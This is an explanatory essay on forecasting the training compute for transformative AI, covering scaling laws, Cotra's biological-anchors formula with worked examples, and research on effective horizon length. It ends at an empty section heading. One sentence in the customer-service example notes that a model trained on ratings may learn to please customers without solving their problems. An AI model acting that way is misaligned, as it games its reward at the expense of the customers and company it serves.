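# Forecasting the training compute for transformative AI: costing individual tasks compared with extrapolating aggregate scaling laws

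## What is being forecast, and two ways to estimate it

Forecasts of transformative AI estimate when AI will change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Many forecasters first estimate how much computation it would take to train an AI system that could do this, and then when a company or government could afford that much. There are two main ways to estimate the computation. Some forecasters estimate how much it would take to train a system to do each of several tasks, such as writing a scientific paper, and build a total from those estimates. Others extend a single curve that describes AI systems as a whole until it reaches a level they regard as transformative.

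The comparison with the industrial revolution is too loose to calculate with, so each forecaster uses something more specific. The *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, a 2023 forecasting tool from the research institute Epoch AI, keeps the general definition but treats scientific research as the kind of task that would be transformative if AI could do it cheaply. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky means systems that can do all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) requires AI that could readily perform practically every cognitive task as well as a human professional, though he notes that AI able to do half of cognitive tasks may already be having a roughly transformative impact. Because these thresholds differ, two forecasters who agree on every technical question can still publish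 different compute estimates.

### Training a model and running it

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, often billions of adjustable numbers. During training, the computer compares the model's predictions with the tokens that actually follow in a large body of text, and adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the predictions. Running the finished model, called inference, leaves the parameters unchanged.

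*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how automation would affect the economy, describes training as a fixed cost, because once a developer has paid for it, anyone with the parameters can copy them and run as many instances as they like. The cost of running a model recurs with every use. The forecasts here mostly concern training, but running compute can partly replace training compute, since a developer can often get better answers from the same model by letting it work longer on each problem. *GATE* estimates that increasing running compute by a factor of 10 to 100 can substitute for about a factor of 10 in training compute, and that this substitution stops working after a few orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

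The unit for all this is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, meaning a single addition or multiplication of the sort computers do with decimal numbers. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, explain how to count them. When the model processes one token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much again, which makes 4 more. So training costs about 6 FLOP per parameter per token:

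C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens.

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) describes Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.4 × 10^12), or about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. Hoffmann and colleagues meant Chinchilla to use the same budget as an earlier model, Gopher, which they put at 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP, so the formula's estimate is about 2% above that budget. For Gopher itself, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the formula gives 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP, which is about an eighth too low. The formula leaves out some of the arithmetic, including a part that grows with the length of text the model handles at once. Errors of this size hardly matter to a forecaster whose estimates span many orders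 of magnitude.

Total FLOP is an amount of computation, and FLOP per second is the speed at which a chip performs it. *GATE* gives the speed of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, as about 10^15 FLOP per second. At full speed, one H100 would need nearly twenty years to train Chinchilla, and a thousand of them would need about a week.

### Loss and scaling laws

Developers usually measure whether training has improved a language model by its cross-entropy loss, where lower is better. To calculate it, they take the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to each correct next token in a test text, then average over the text. A model that always assigned the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 (using natural logarithms), and one that always assigned it one tenth would have a loss of 2.3.

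A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that relates loss to model size, the amount of data or training compute. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls as a power of each of these when the other two are not limiting it. The exponents are small, so doubling the number of parameters lowers the loss by only about 5%. In their fit for compute the exponent is 0.05, so ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%. Halving the loss would take 2^20 (about a million) times the compute, which is why people who work with scaling laws count in orders of magnitude.

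Their formula would go to zero if one kept adding compute, which they recognised could not happen, since text is never perfectly predictable. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a version with a floor:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here E is the loss that even an ideal model would have, the second term is the penalty for having too few parameters, and the third is the penalty for too little training data. A, B, α and β are fitted constants.

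The two papers also disagreed about how to divide a given amount of compute between model size and data. With ten times more compute, Kaplan and colleagues would have made the model 5.5 times larger and used only 1.8 times more data. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that both should grow equally, by a little over three times each. They attributed part of the disagreement to the earlier team's use of the same training schedule for every model, whatever the amount of data, which made short runs perform worse than they could have. They tested their rule by training Chinchilla, which outperformed Gopher with the same compute and a quarter of the parameters. The resulting rule of thumb is about 20 training tokens per parameter. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, developers now often choose to use many more, because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run.

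This episode shows that a scaling law can hold over many orders of magnitude and still have the wrong exponents for a particular use. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep learning theory, accordingly calls such a law a local empirical model and warns against reading it as a universal theorem. The episode also shows that a forecaster can't determine from a formula for loss alone how low the loss must be before a model could run a laboratory.

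### Compute required and compute available

Forecasters who use compute to predict when transformative AI will arrive make two estimates. The first is the training requirement, which is the compute needed to train a system that meets their definition. The second is the compute available each year, which is the money someone would spend on a single training run multiplied by the FLOP a dollar buys. For 2023, for example, Epoch AI started with a largest run costing $61 million at 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, or about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. The forecast year is the one in which the available compute overtakes the requirement. Because nobody knows the requirement precisely, Epoch AI draws it and the growth rates from probability distributions and repeats the calculation many times. The probability of transformative AI by 2040, for instance, is the share of repetitions in which there is enough compute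 by that year.

This split is attractive because one half of it, chip prices and training budgets, has a history that forecasters can plot and extend. The compute requirement has no such history, because nobody had trained a transformative system when these forecasts were made, and most of the argument is about how to estimate it.

The split also assumes that compute is what limits AI. *GATE* defends this assumption because simple functions of compute have predicted the performance of AI systems remarkably well, and few other factors predict it as well after accounting for better software. Karnofsky considers the approach the most informative available, but notes that training also requires researchers, experiments and a way to give the system a huge number of tries at the task. Providing those tries is easy when the task is predicting text, but may be prohibitively hard when it is running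 a research programme. The method is therefore best read as estimating when the training run becomes affordable, which could be well before anyone manages to carry it out.

### Effective compute, and why a requirement needs a year

As algorithms improve, they need fewer FLOP to reach the same performance. Chinchilla is a small example, since it outperformed Gopher with the same amount of training compute. Forecasters account for this with effective compute, which Davidson defines as physical compute multiplied by the quality of the software. If one FLOP with 2025 algorithms achieves as much as ten FLOP with 2020 algorithms, then a 2025 run of 10^26 physical FLOP counts as 10^27 effective FLOP in 2020 terms.

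A training requirement is of little use unless the forecaster states which year's algorithms it assumes. Suppose a transformative system would take 10^32 FLOP to train with 2020 algorithms. If software has become ten times more efficient by 2025, the same system needs only 10^31 physical FLOP. A forecaster can account for that progress by lowering the requirement or by raising the compute available, and either gives the same date, but doing both would count the progress twice.

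The size of the correction is uncertain. The studies that *GATE* draws on found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 9 to 16 months. Over five years, algorithms would become about 13 times more efficient at the slow end of that range and about 100 times more efficient at the fast end. If two people quote the same compute requirement, but one assumes 2020 algorithms and the other 2025 algorithms, their estimates differ by one to two orders of magnitude once adjusted to the same year.

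Effective compute also assumes, as Davidson states explicitly, that some quantity of compute, however large, would have been enough to train the system with the ideas of 2020, if experts had been given a few years to experiment with it. Better algorithms then only reduce that quantity. Someone who thinks transformative AI needs an idea that no amount of 2020-style training could replace will deny that any such quantity exists. A milder objection, which *GATE* acknowledges, is that effective compute represents all algorithmic progress as a single multiplier, although an improvement may be worth more in a large training run than in a small one.

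### Costing tasks, or extending a curve

The task-level method estimates the cost of training a model to do a particular task. Karnofsky describes this cost as depending on the model's size and the kind of task it has to learn. A million tries at a task that takes an hour involve 3,600 times as much work as a million tries at a task that takes a second. On this reasoning, training a model to classify photographs is cheap, and training one to write scientific papers is very expensive. For a model ten times the size of a human brain, with tries that each last days to months, he reported a cost of around a million trillion dollars at 2021 prices, far more than all the wealth in the world. But this figure assumes that the tries have to be that long. A model that has learned to write a good next sentence can write an essay one sentence at a time, without training on whole essays. If the hardest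 tasks can be broken up in this way, the cost falls by orders of magnitude.

The aggregate route extrapolates scaling laws instead of estimating the compute each task needs. In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) extend the loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues to the point where an expert judge would have to read a great deal of a model's output, for instance as much as a scientific manuscript, to tell it from a human's. They take the compute at that point as their estimate and regard it as an upper bound. *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* calls this the "Direct Approach" because it applies scaling laws directly to estimating how much compute AI needs.

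Barnett and Besiroglu criticise the leading task-level forecast for having many free variables, spreading its answer over more than 20 orders of magnitude, and making no predictions about anything short of human-level AI, so nobody can check it along the way. The complaint about checking is fair, and a loss curve does better because the next large training run can test it. But such a run cannot confirm that the chosen level of loss is the one at which AI becomes transformative. The task-level route requires judgement about which tasks to include, how much compute each needs and how to combine them, while much of the judgement in the aggregate route goes into choosing a single threshold.

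Most of the later work descends from the forecast they were criticising, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, which Ajeya Cotra circulated in 2020 while at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. It estimates the compute requirement by comparison with the human brain and with evolution. Davidson kept Cotra's distribution over requirements but allowed for larger budgets and for AI speeding up its own development, among other changes. His median year for AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks was 2043, compared with 2053 for hers. Barnett and Besiroglu published their loss-based alternative in the same year as Davidson's forecast. *GATE* (2025) links effective compute to the share of work tasks that AI can automate, and that share to economic growth. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI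 systems, proposed tracking AI by its time horizon, the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a given success rate.

Some of these works combine the two approaches. Cotra's forecast is task-level, but she estimated how much data a very large model would need using scaling exponents from Kaplan and colleagues, which Hoffmann and colleagues revised two years later. Kwa and colleagues built an aggregate trend from individual tasks. They collected 170 tasks, mostly in software, and timed skilled people on most of them. They then reduced each AI model's results to one number, its time horizon, and fitted a single trend to the models' time horizons by release date. Pooling the tasks is reasonable to the extent that models that succeed at one task tend to succeed at others, and the average correlation they report is about 0.73. They also found that time horizons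 can differ by a large factor between kinds of work, so a trend fitted to software tasks may be a poor guide to the rest of the economy.

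## Calculating the training compute for one task

To estimate the training compute for one task, Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, multiplies the amount of arithmetic the model does per second of experience by the length of each training example and the number of examples a model of that size needs. All three depend on how the forecaster defines the task, so the definition comes first.

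### Specifying the task

Cotra's example of an ordinary task is handling customer service calls. A developer would first train a language model on a large body of internet text, so that it writes passable English. The developer would then train it further on transcripts of recorded calls, to predict what the company's representative said next. In use, the model would receive a live transcript of the customer's words, other software would turn its replies into speech, and a human could take over when necessary. To improve it, the developer would collect ratings of calls from supervisors or customers, train a second model to predict those ratings, and reward the first model when the predicted rating was high. (Training by reward is called reinforcement learning.)

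The forecaster has to decide where the task begins and ends. In Cotra's version, the model only holds the conversation. A real representative may also spend the next week tracking down a missing parcel, and training a model to do that too would require much longer examples, which are harder to collect. Cotra draws a similar boundary for venture capitalists. Much of their job consists of fairly separate decisions about whether to invest in a company, and a model could learn to make those decisions without learning to maintain professional relationships over many years. But a forecaster who draws the boundary this narrowly has estimated the training compute for automating only part of a job, and should not report it as the figure for the whole job.

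The standard of success changes what the model learns from. If success means replying as the company's representatives do, the model can learn from every word in the transcripts, though it will also learn the representatives' bad habits. A model trained to get high ratings can become better than the representatives, but it gets only one rating per call and may also learn to please the customer without solving the problem.

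The calculation also has to account for reliability. Suppose a call takes 20 replies and the model gets each one right 99% of the time, independently of the others. It will complete only about 82% of calls without a mistake. To complete 99% of them without a mistake, it would have to get 99.95% of its replies right. A model that gets 99% of replies right might already save a company money if a human is ready to take over, but the company might not be able to use it at all otherwise.

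The last decision is whether the model should learn the task itself or learn to pick up new tasks. For example, a model could learn to answer calls for one phone company, or it could learn to join any company, pick up its products and rules in the first week and then answer calls, as a new employee does. The second approach is called meta-learning, in which the ordinary training algorithm produces a model with its own, faster way of learning. Cotra thought a single model would probably need this ability to be transformative, because ordinary training takes far more experience than people need. The AI system AlphaStar played the strategy game StarCraft for the equivalent of 400,000 years, while professional players practise for a few years.

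Meta-learning makes each training example much longer. One example for the phone company's model is a reply or a call, but one example for the model that learns on the job is the whole first week, since nobody can tell how well it has learned until the week ends. A 40-hour week is 800 times as long as a three-minute call.

### The formula

Cotra's formula is:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

- F is the number of FLOP the model performs per subjective second.
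- H is the number of subjective seconds in one data point. Cotra calls this the effective horizon length, and it is roughly how much experience the model must process to tell whether a small change to it helped.
- P is the number of parameters.
- K and α are constants, and K × P^α is the number of data points that a model with P parameters needs.

Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* explains that a subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person can in one second. People read three or four words per second, so a language model's subjective second is the time it takes to read that many. F does not depend on how fast the chips are. If a model performs a thousand times as many FLOP per second as a human brain but also reads a thousand times as fast, its F is the same as the brain's.

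The units work out. FLOP per subjective second, times subjective seconds per data point, times data points, leaves FLOP.

Cotra takes her values for the constants, K = 1,700 and α = 0.8, from Part 2 of her report, where she reviewed theory and evidence from existing models and gave each constant a probability distribution. Many theoretical results imply that data should grow in proportion to parameters, which would make α equal to 1. The language-model experiments of Kaplan and colleagues implied 0.74 or 0.37, depending on the result used, and experiments on other kinds of prediction implied 1.39. Cotra chose 0.8 as a compromise and put a wide distribution around it.

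The meaning of K depends on α, so a forecaster who changes one must also change the other. K is the number of data points per parameter only when α is 1. For a model with three billion parameters, raising α from 0.8 to 1 while leaving K at 1,700 would multiply the training compute by nearly 80.

GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, allows a rough check of Cotra's central values. It has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens. If each token counts as a data point, Cotra's values imply that a model of that size should be trained on 1.7 trillion tokens, more than five times as many as OpenAI used. Hoffmann and colleagues later recommended 20 tokens per parameter, which would be 3.5 trillion.

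As Cotra states it, the formula has no separate term for the compute used to adjust the model's parameters during training. F covers only running the model, which at 2 FLOP per parameter per token comes to 1.05 × 10^23 FLOP over the whole of GPT-3's training. *Fermi estimate of future training runs* (2021), a shorter exercise that relies heavily on Cotra's work, puts the full training run at 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP. The other two thirds was used to adjust the parameters. A careful forecaster might therefore triple the formula's result, although Cotra's constants are uncertain by much more than a factor of three. The formula also omits the compute for simulating whatever world the model acts in, such as a game, which Cotra expected to be small compared with the compute for running the model.

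It is more doubtful whether constants that suit language models apply to other tasks. According to *The effect of horizon length on scaling laws*, training compute in reinforcement learning also follows a power law in model size, with a similar exponent, but the multiplier can vary a lot between environments. The paper also suggests that compute rises less steeply with the horizon than Cotra's simple proportionality implies, at least if we ignore how rarely some tasks give any reward.

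### Learning an unfamiliar video game

Cotra applied the formula to a model that could learn to play a new video game as quickly as a person. This is a meta-learning task, because the model would meet the game for the first time and have to work out how to play it. People typically need several hours to play an unfamiliar game well, and she assumed that each data point lasts one subjective hour, so H is 3,600. She assumed that the model performs 10^11 FLOP per subjective second and has 3 × 10^9 parameters. The calculation then runs as follows:

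1. (3 × 10^9)^0.8 is about 3.8 × 10^7, and multiplying by 1,700 gives 6.5 × 10^10 data points.
2. At 3,600 subjective seconds each, that makes 2.3 × 10^14 subjective seconds of play.
3. At 10^11 FLOP per subjective second, the training run takes 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

Cotra rounds this to 2 × 10^25 FLOP. At 10^17 FLOP per dollar, that much compute would cost about $200 million. The model would play for 65 billion hours, or more than seven million years, which is about 18 times as long as AlphaStar played.

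Her report misprints this calculation, with 10^11, the value of F, in place of P. As printed, the calculation gives about 4 × 10^26 FLOP and a cost of nearly $4 billion. Her stated result is unaffected because it follows from P = 3 × 10^9, the parameter count she gives just before.

The price per FLOP is also approximate. Cotra calls 10^17 FLOP per dollar optimistic for a well-optimised run in 2020, while *Fermi estimate of future training runs* gives the same figure as roughly what the developers of GPT-3 and AlphaStar got. Either way, training the game-learning model would have cost far more than any published training run of the time, and such a model isn't particularly valuable, so Cotra was not surprised that nobody had made one.

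### Changing one input at a time

The table repeats the calculation with different inputs. The first row uses Cotra's inputs, without her rounding, and each of the other rows makes one change to them. Two rows cover a tenfold increase in parameters, because a larger model of the usual kind also performs more FLOP each time it runs.

| Change | Data points | Training FLOP | Cost at 10^17 FLOP per dollar |
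| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 6.5 × 10^10 | 2.3 × 10^25 | $230 million |
| 20 data points per parameter | 6.0 × 10^10 | 2.2 × 10^25 | $220 million |
| Horizon of one minute | 6.5 × 10^10 | 3.9 × 10^23 | $3.9 million |
| Ten times the parameters, same F | 4.1 × 10^11 | 1.5 × 10^26 | $1.5 billion |
| Ten times the parameters and ten times F | 4.1 × 10^11 | 1.5 × 10^27 | $15 billion |

Using the data rule of Hoffmann and colleagues makes almost no difference here, but only because of the model's size. With Cotra's constants, a model with three billion parameters needs about 22 data points per parameter, close to the 20 required by the newer rule. The two rules agree at about 4.4 billion parameters, and the gap between them widens for larger models. At 3 × 10^14 parameters, her central guess for a transformative model, her constants give only about 2 data points per parameter, so the newer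 rule requires about nine times as much training compute.

Soon after Hoffmann and colleagues published their result, nostalgebraist (2022), in *[Link] Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, asked what it meant for Cotra's forecast. Jacob Hilton answered that training a model 100,000 times larger than current ones would take ten times more compute than she had estimated. This seems backwards, since Hoffmann and colleagues had shown how to get better performance from the same compute. As nostalgebraist explained, it happens because Cotra fixes the size of the model in advance by comparing it with the brain. If developers find that a smaller model with more data does just as well, her formula keeps the large model and adds the data. Her method is always waiting for a "sufficiently expensive model", however good the cheaper ones become. (He also noted that her distribution for α was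 broad enough to include the new result.)

Applying the newer rule to this task is also hard to justify. The rule comes from experiments with text, which give no particular reason to think that a game-learning model needs 20 hours of play per parameter.

The other changes matter much more. Shortening the horizon from an hour to a minute divides the training compute by 60. A one-minute horizon might be reasonable if the games gave feedback often enough to show within a minute whether the model was learning well. Making the model ten times larger multiplies the compute by 63 if F grows too, because size then increases both F and the number of data points. Doubling the size multiplies the compute by about 3.5, compared with 2 for doubling the horizon.

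For hard tasks, though, the horizon contributes the most uncertainty to the estimate, because forecasters know so little about it. Cotra, who called it her biggest source of uncertainty, considered anything from one subjective second to several subjective years plausible for a transformative model. That range spans about eight orders of magnitude, and her median estimates accordingly run from about 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP. For the video game, the plausible range is much narrower, perhaps a minute to several hours, so the horizon and the size of the model contribute about equally to the uncertainty.

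### A cheaper version that nobody had built

Cotra also used the game to test a more optimistic idea. Evolution did not set every connection in a mouse's brain separately. It searched over genomes, and a mouse's genome, like a human's, holds only about 7.5 × 10^8 bytes of information. If finding a good learner means finding only that much information, a developer might need far fewer of the long and expensive data points. Cotra assumed one hour-long data point for each byte of the genome and kept F at 10^11. The training run would then take

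10^11 × 3,600 × (7.5 × 10^8) = 2.7 × 10^23 FLOP

which is about one eighty-seventh of the earlier estimate. At the same price it would cost $2.7 million. (Her report prints $2.25 million, but her inputs give the higher figure.)

Several laboratories could have afforded a $2.7 million training run in 2020. The largest published runs had already cost a few million dollars each, and researchers had tried meta-learning in various ways. Yet no model could learn a complex new skill, such as a game, over several subjective minutes. GPT-3 could pick up many language tasks from a few examples, but Cotra thought a person would know how to do most of these from the description and finish them in under a minute. If $2.7 million had been enough to train a model that could learn games this way, somebody would probably have done it, whereas the lack of such a model would be expected if the price was $200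 million. She took this as substantial evidence against the lower estimate.

The reasoning is sound, but the figure of $2.7 million assumes one data point per parameter, whereas her own formula, K × P^α, gives about 29 per parameter for a model with 7.5 × 10^8 of them. Applying the formula throughout gives a training run of 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which would cost about $77 million. No published run had come near that, so the absence of such models would have been much weaker evidence. They may also have been absent because nobody had put together a large enough variety of games to train on, or because nobody with a few million dollars to spend wanted a model that learned games. The evidence counts mainly against the assumptions that give the lowest cost. A forecaster could still believe that the genome limits how many long examples a model needs, and expect each byte to require a few dozen of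 them.

### Choosing the size of the model

If nobody has yet trained a model to do the task, F and P must be estimated by comparison with something else. For the video game, Cotra compared the model with animals. She thought there was solid evidence that mice can learn complex behaviours and more ambiguous evidence about smaller animals, so she guessed that the model would need to be larger than the equivalent of a bee's brain and smaller than that of a mouse's. A mouse has about 10^12 synapses, the connections between its neurons, and she inferred that its brain performs about 10^12 FLOP per second. She chose a tenth of that for the model.

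This comparison is weak in several places. The conversion from synapses to FLOP assumes that a mouse's neurons fire about as often as a human's, and that each firing is equivalent to as much computation in both species. Estimates for the human brain range from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. Mice also don't learn video games, and Cotra admitted that what she had seen them learn was simpler and quicker. She argued that evolution had selected mice for survival, so a model of the same size trained only to learn new games should do it better. That may be right, but it is a guess about how much of a mouse's brain goes into learning. She also describes her figures as the least that the model would need, so $200 million is closer to a minimum than to a best estimate. The last row of the table shows a model with the full F of a mouse and parameters to match, which would cost $15 billion.

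To get from F to P, Cotra looked at ordinary neural networks, which perform between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter each time they run. She then asked how many times per second a model would need to run to keep up with a person. People speak about 2.5 words per second, read about 4, and take between a tenth and a quarter of a second to react to something. Each synapse in a human brain fires between 0.1 and 2 times per second. From these figures she concluded that between 0.1 and 10 runs per second should be enough. Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second. She settled on about 30, so an F of 10^11 gives three billion parameters. The full range gives anywhere from 10^8 to 10^12 parameters. For the video game, with F and H unchanged, the training cost would then be between $15 million and $24 billion.

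*Fermi estimate of future training runs* uses the brain to set an upper limit instead. It assumes that each time a model runs, it could do as much computation as the brain does in one second, using about 10 FLOP per parameter. This gives between 10^12 and 10^16 parameters. The estimate then roughly doubles both figures, because a model whose size is balanced against its training data needs to be about twice as large as one trained until it stops improving. A model of that size should match a person at anything the person can do in less than a second. The essay argues that most tasks need much less, since small models can already recognise handwritten digits or choose a competent move in the board game Go.

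This upper limit is more defensible than Cotra's comparison with mice, because it does not depend on deciding which animal is clever enough. But it doesn't narrow the estimate much, because if F grows with P, a range of four orders of magnitude in size becomes about seven in training compute. The argument covers longer tasks only if a model can do them as a series of one-second steps, which the essay calls a reasonable bet.

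A forecaster can also start from existing models. In 2020 Microsoft had a model with 0.37 billion parameters that completed lines of computer code, and Cotra thought models like it were already a little useful to programmers. That is good evidence that a model of about that size can do a basic version of the task. A model's failure is harder to interpret. GPT-3 had nearly 500 times as many parameters and was trained on the equivalent of 3,000 years of text, yet Cotra considered it much less useful than a person in virtually every job that depends on language. It might have needed more parameters, more data, or training on longer tasks, and its failure alone does not show which.

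Chinchilla outperformed Gopher with a quarter of the parameters, so a forecaster who had seen only Gopher succeed at some task might have wrongly concluded that the task needed 280 billion parameters. A comment on *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* criticizes Cotra's report for using parameter count to predict what a model could do without also including the quantity of data. The scaling laws of 2020 had made parameter count look like the best predictor.

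Scaling laws can also give a model size directly from a compute budget. *Fermi estimate of future training runs* uses the formula of Kaplan and colleagues to find the size that gives the lowest loss for a given amount of compute. For GPT-3's budget of 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP, the formula gives 127 billion parameters, reasonably close to the actual 175 billion. The agreement is not very impressive, since OpenAI used the same research to design GPT-3. With 20 tokens per parameter, the same budget gives only about 51 billion. This calculation also finds the best model for a given budget, which may be far too small for the task or much larger than the task needs.

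## Estimating how long a task's feedback takes

For hard tasks, most of the uncertainty in the estimate comes from H, the effective horizon length. Forecasters usually have to infer H from how and when the task gives feedback, and researchers disagree about whether anyone can do that accurately enough to be useful.

### What the effective horizon length measures

Cotra defines the effective horizon length as the average amount of data a model must process before we can tell, with a given level of confidence, whether a small change to the model made it better or worse.

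The definition refers to small changes because training consists of very many of them. Suppose a change raises a model's success rate at some task from 50% to 51%. To be fairly sure the improvement wasn't luck, a developer would have to try the old and new versions about 20,000 times each. The comparison takes 11 hours of experience if each attempt lasts a second, and four and a half years if each lasts an hour. If noisier feedback made the results vary three times as much by chance, the developer would need nine times as many attempts. A training algorithm doesn't compare versions in pairs like this, but the statistics are similar, because it has to average over enough examples to determine which way to adjust the parameters. This is why H multiplies everything else in Cotra's formula.

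Besides delay, Cotra lists other things that lengthen the horizon: feedback that comes rarely, feedback that is a noisy or biased substitute for the real goal, consequences that depend on chance, and situations that are very rare but matter a great deal. *Beyond The Last Horizon*, an essay by a group of forecasters called the AI Futures Project, quotes this passage at length.

Epoch's *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, a review of whether horizons can predict training compute, contrasts balancing a pole on one's hand with running a company. Someone balancing a pole learns within a fraction of a second whether a movement helped, while someone running a company may wait months or years to learn whether a decision did. A year is about a hundred million times as long as a third of a second, so the horizons could differ by eight orders of magnitude. If training a model to balance the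 pole cost $1, then under the formula, training a model of the same size to run the company would cost $100 million.

The definition's units are a problem because Cotra counts data in seconds, while people normally count it in examples, tokens or bits. In her formula, H becomes seconds per data point, and the subjective second is supposed to connect the two kinds of unit. That works fairly well for reading, since we know how fast people read, but it is much less clear how much data a manager takes in per second. The definition and the formula also don't quite match. Taken literally, the definition covers the whole comparison in the example above, with its 40,000 attempts, whereas the formula requires the length of one attempt. In practice, forecasters use the length of the feedback loop and adjust it for noise.

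Cotra intends the effective horizon length to be whatever quantity the data requirement is proportional to, so the proportionality is true by definition. An experiment can only test whether the requirement is also proportional to something a forecaster can observe, such as the delay before a reward.

### Experiments on games and handwritten digits

Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, ran such experiments at OpenAI. They first had to find a measure of performance that improves smoothly with compute, since an agent learning a game has no equivalent of a language model's loss. In StarPilot, a shooting game, the agent gets one point for each enemy it destroys and ten for reaching the end of the level. It takes some skill to score 5 or 10, but not much more to score 15 or 20, so scores rise unevenly during training. The researchers replaced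 each score with its "intrinsic performance", the least compute with which any model of the same family could reach that score. They then fitted:

I^(−β) = (N_c / N)^(α_N) + (E_c / E)^(α_E)

Here I is intrinsic performance, N is the number of parameters, E is the number of interactions with the game, and the other symbols are fitted constants. As in the loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, one term is a penalty for having too few parameters and the other for too little experience. The formula implies that the best model size for a compute budget C grows as C^x, where x = 1 / (1 + α_N / α_E).

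They tested it on three games from Procgen, a set of simple video games, each at two difficulty levels; on a one-on-one version of the strategy game Dota 2; and on a toy task using MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. In Procgen and MNIST, their models ranged from 1/64 of the default size to 8 times the default. The last column of the table shows their exponents converted into Cotra's α, given that compute is proportional to N × E.

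| Environment | Interactions per run | x, exponent for model size | Implied α, exponent for data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Procgen | 200 million | 0.40 to 0.65 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Dota 2 | 13.6 to 82.6 billion | about 0.76 | 0.3 |
| MNIST | 34 million | 0.66 to 0.80 | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| Language (Hoffmann and colleagues) | – | about 0.50 | 1 |

These differences matter a great deal when extrapolating to much larger models. Making a model a million times larger would multiply its data requirement by about 30 if α were 0.25, and by a billion if α were 1.5. But Hilton and colleagues warn against taking the exponents literally, because they took snapshots of single training runs instead of doing a separate run for each compute budget. A similar shortcut had misled Kaplan and colleagues. Hilton and colleagues think x might be about 0.5 everywhere if measured carefully, but consider their results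 inconclusive on this.

They were more confident that the multiplier differs between tasks. A model of a given size needed about 2,000 times as much training on Dota 2 as on MNIST to make the best use of its compute, even though the exponents for the two were similar. Earlier work had found a factor of only about 20 between small images and text. Longer horizons are a plausible explanation for the gap between Dota 2 and MNIST, but those tasks also differ in many other ways.

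The digit task let them vary the horizon by itself. The model sees a digit, labels it, and immediately gets a reward of 1 if the label is right and 0 if it is wrong. The researchers changed the training algorithm so that it gave each label credit for later rewards as well, over a horizon h of between 1 and 256 steps. Since later digits have nothing to do with the current label, this only added noise. They worked out that the variance of the estimated direction for adjusting the parameters should be roughly:

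Σ + Π × (h + 1/h − 2)

Σ is the noise that comes with the task, and Π reflects the noise from crediting the wrong actions. The second part is zero when the horizon h is 1 and grows almost in proportion to h when the horizon is long. Doubling the number of examples per update offsets a doubling of the variance, so the number of interactions needed to reach a given accuracy should be a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to the horizon. The measured number of interactions needed to reach 99% accuracy was close to this prediction, though the fit was worse for short horizons and larger models.

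Because of the fixed amount, lengthening a short horizon raises the total much less than lengthening a long one by the same factor. Suppose a task needs 100 million interactions plus another million for each step of the horizon. Going from 1 step to 10 raises the total by only 9%, while going from 1,000 steps to 10,000 raises it about ninefold. In the formulas fitted to the digit task, the compute budget for which a million-parameter model is the best size is only about five times larger at a horizon of 256 than at a horizon of 1. That figure is rough because the larger models did not train for long enough at the longer horizons.

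Hilton and colleagues concluded that, for forecasts based on biological anchors, lengthening a task's horizon will eventually raise the compute in proportion, without changing the exponent. But they did not know whether the part of the compute that doesn't depend on the horizon is ever small enough to ignore in realistic tasks. The toy task also leaves out much of what makes long tasks hard. Its digits are independent of each other, so the model never has to set up a situation now to benefit later, and it never has to search for actions that earn any reward at all.

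### Whether horizons are useful for forecasting

Epoch's review examines the "horizon length hypothesis", under which training compute is proportional to the horizon multiplied by a power of the model's size, with the same power for every task. The hypothesis has some theoretical support. Besides the results that imply an α of 1, longer horizons in reinforcement learning make the estimated adjustments noisier, as in the digit task, so training needs proportionally more samples.

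Measured exponents for data vary widely, from about 0.3 to 1.6 according to one reader of the review. Epoch's author thought many of the measurements were wrong and that the true exponent was more likely than not 1, the value Hoffmann and colleagues found in the most careful study. He took the errors of very capable teams as a sign that measuring a task's horizon would also be hard. This inference is a bit loose, since those teams had mismeasured the effect of model size and weren't trying to measure horizons. But measuring the multiplier for a task would require equally well-tuned training runs, and the review argues that only a handful of organisations could do them, and only for training methods that already exist.

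Forecasters can instead reason about how long the feedback takes, but this tends to give estimates that are too high. A person learning to run a company may wait years for some lessons, but they find out within minutes whether an explanation confused an employee, and within weeks whether customers accept a new price. Nobody knows how to divide the job into such pieces and weigh them. The review tentatively concludes that forecasters can't use the hypothesis in practice to estimate the compute for transformative AI, because horizons are hard to measure and training techniques can avoid much of the long-horizon work. The author would keep a broad range of horizons, as Cotra did, and lean towards the short end, because developers have often turned long problems into short ones.

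### Ways to shorten the feedback

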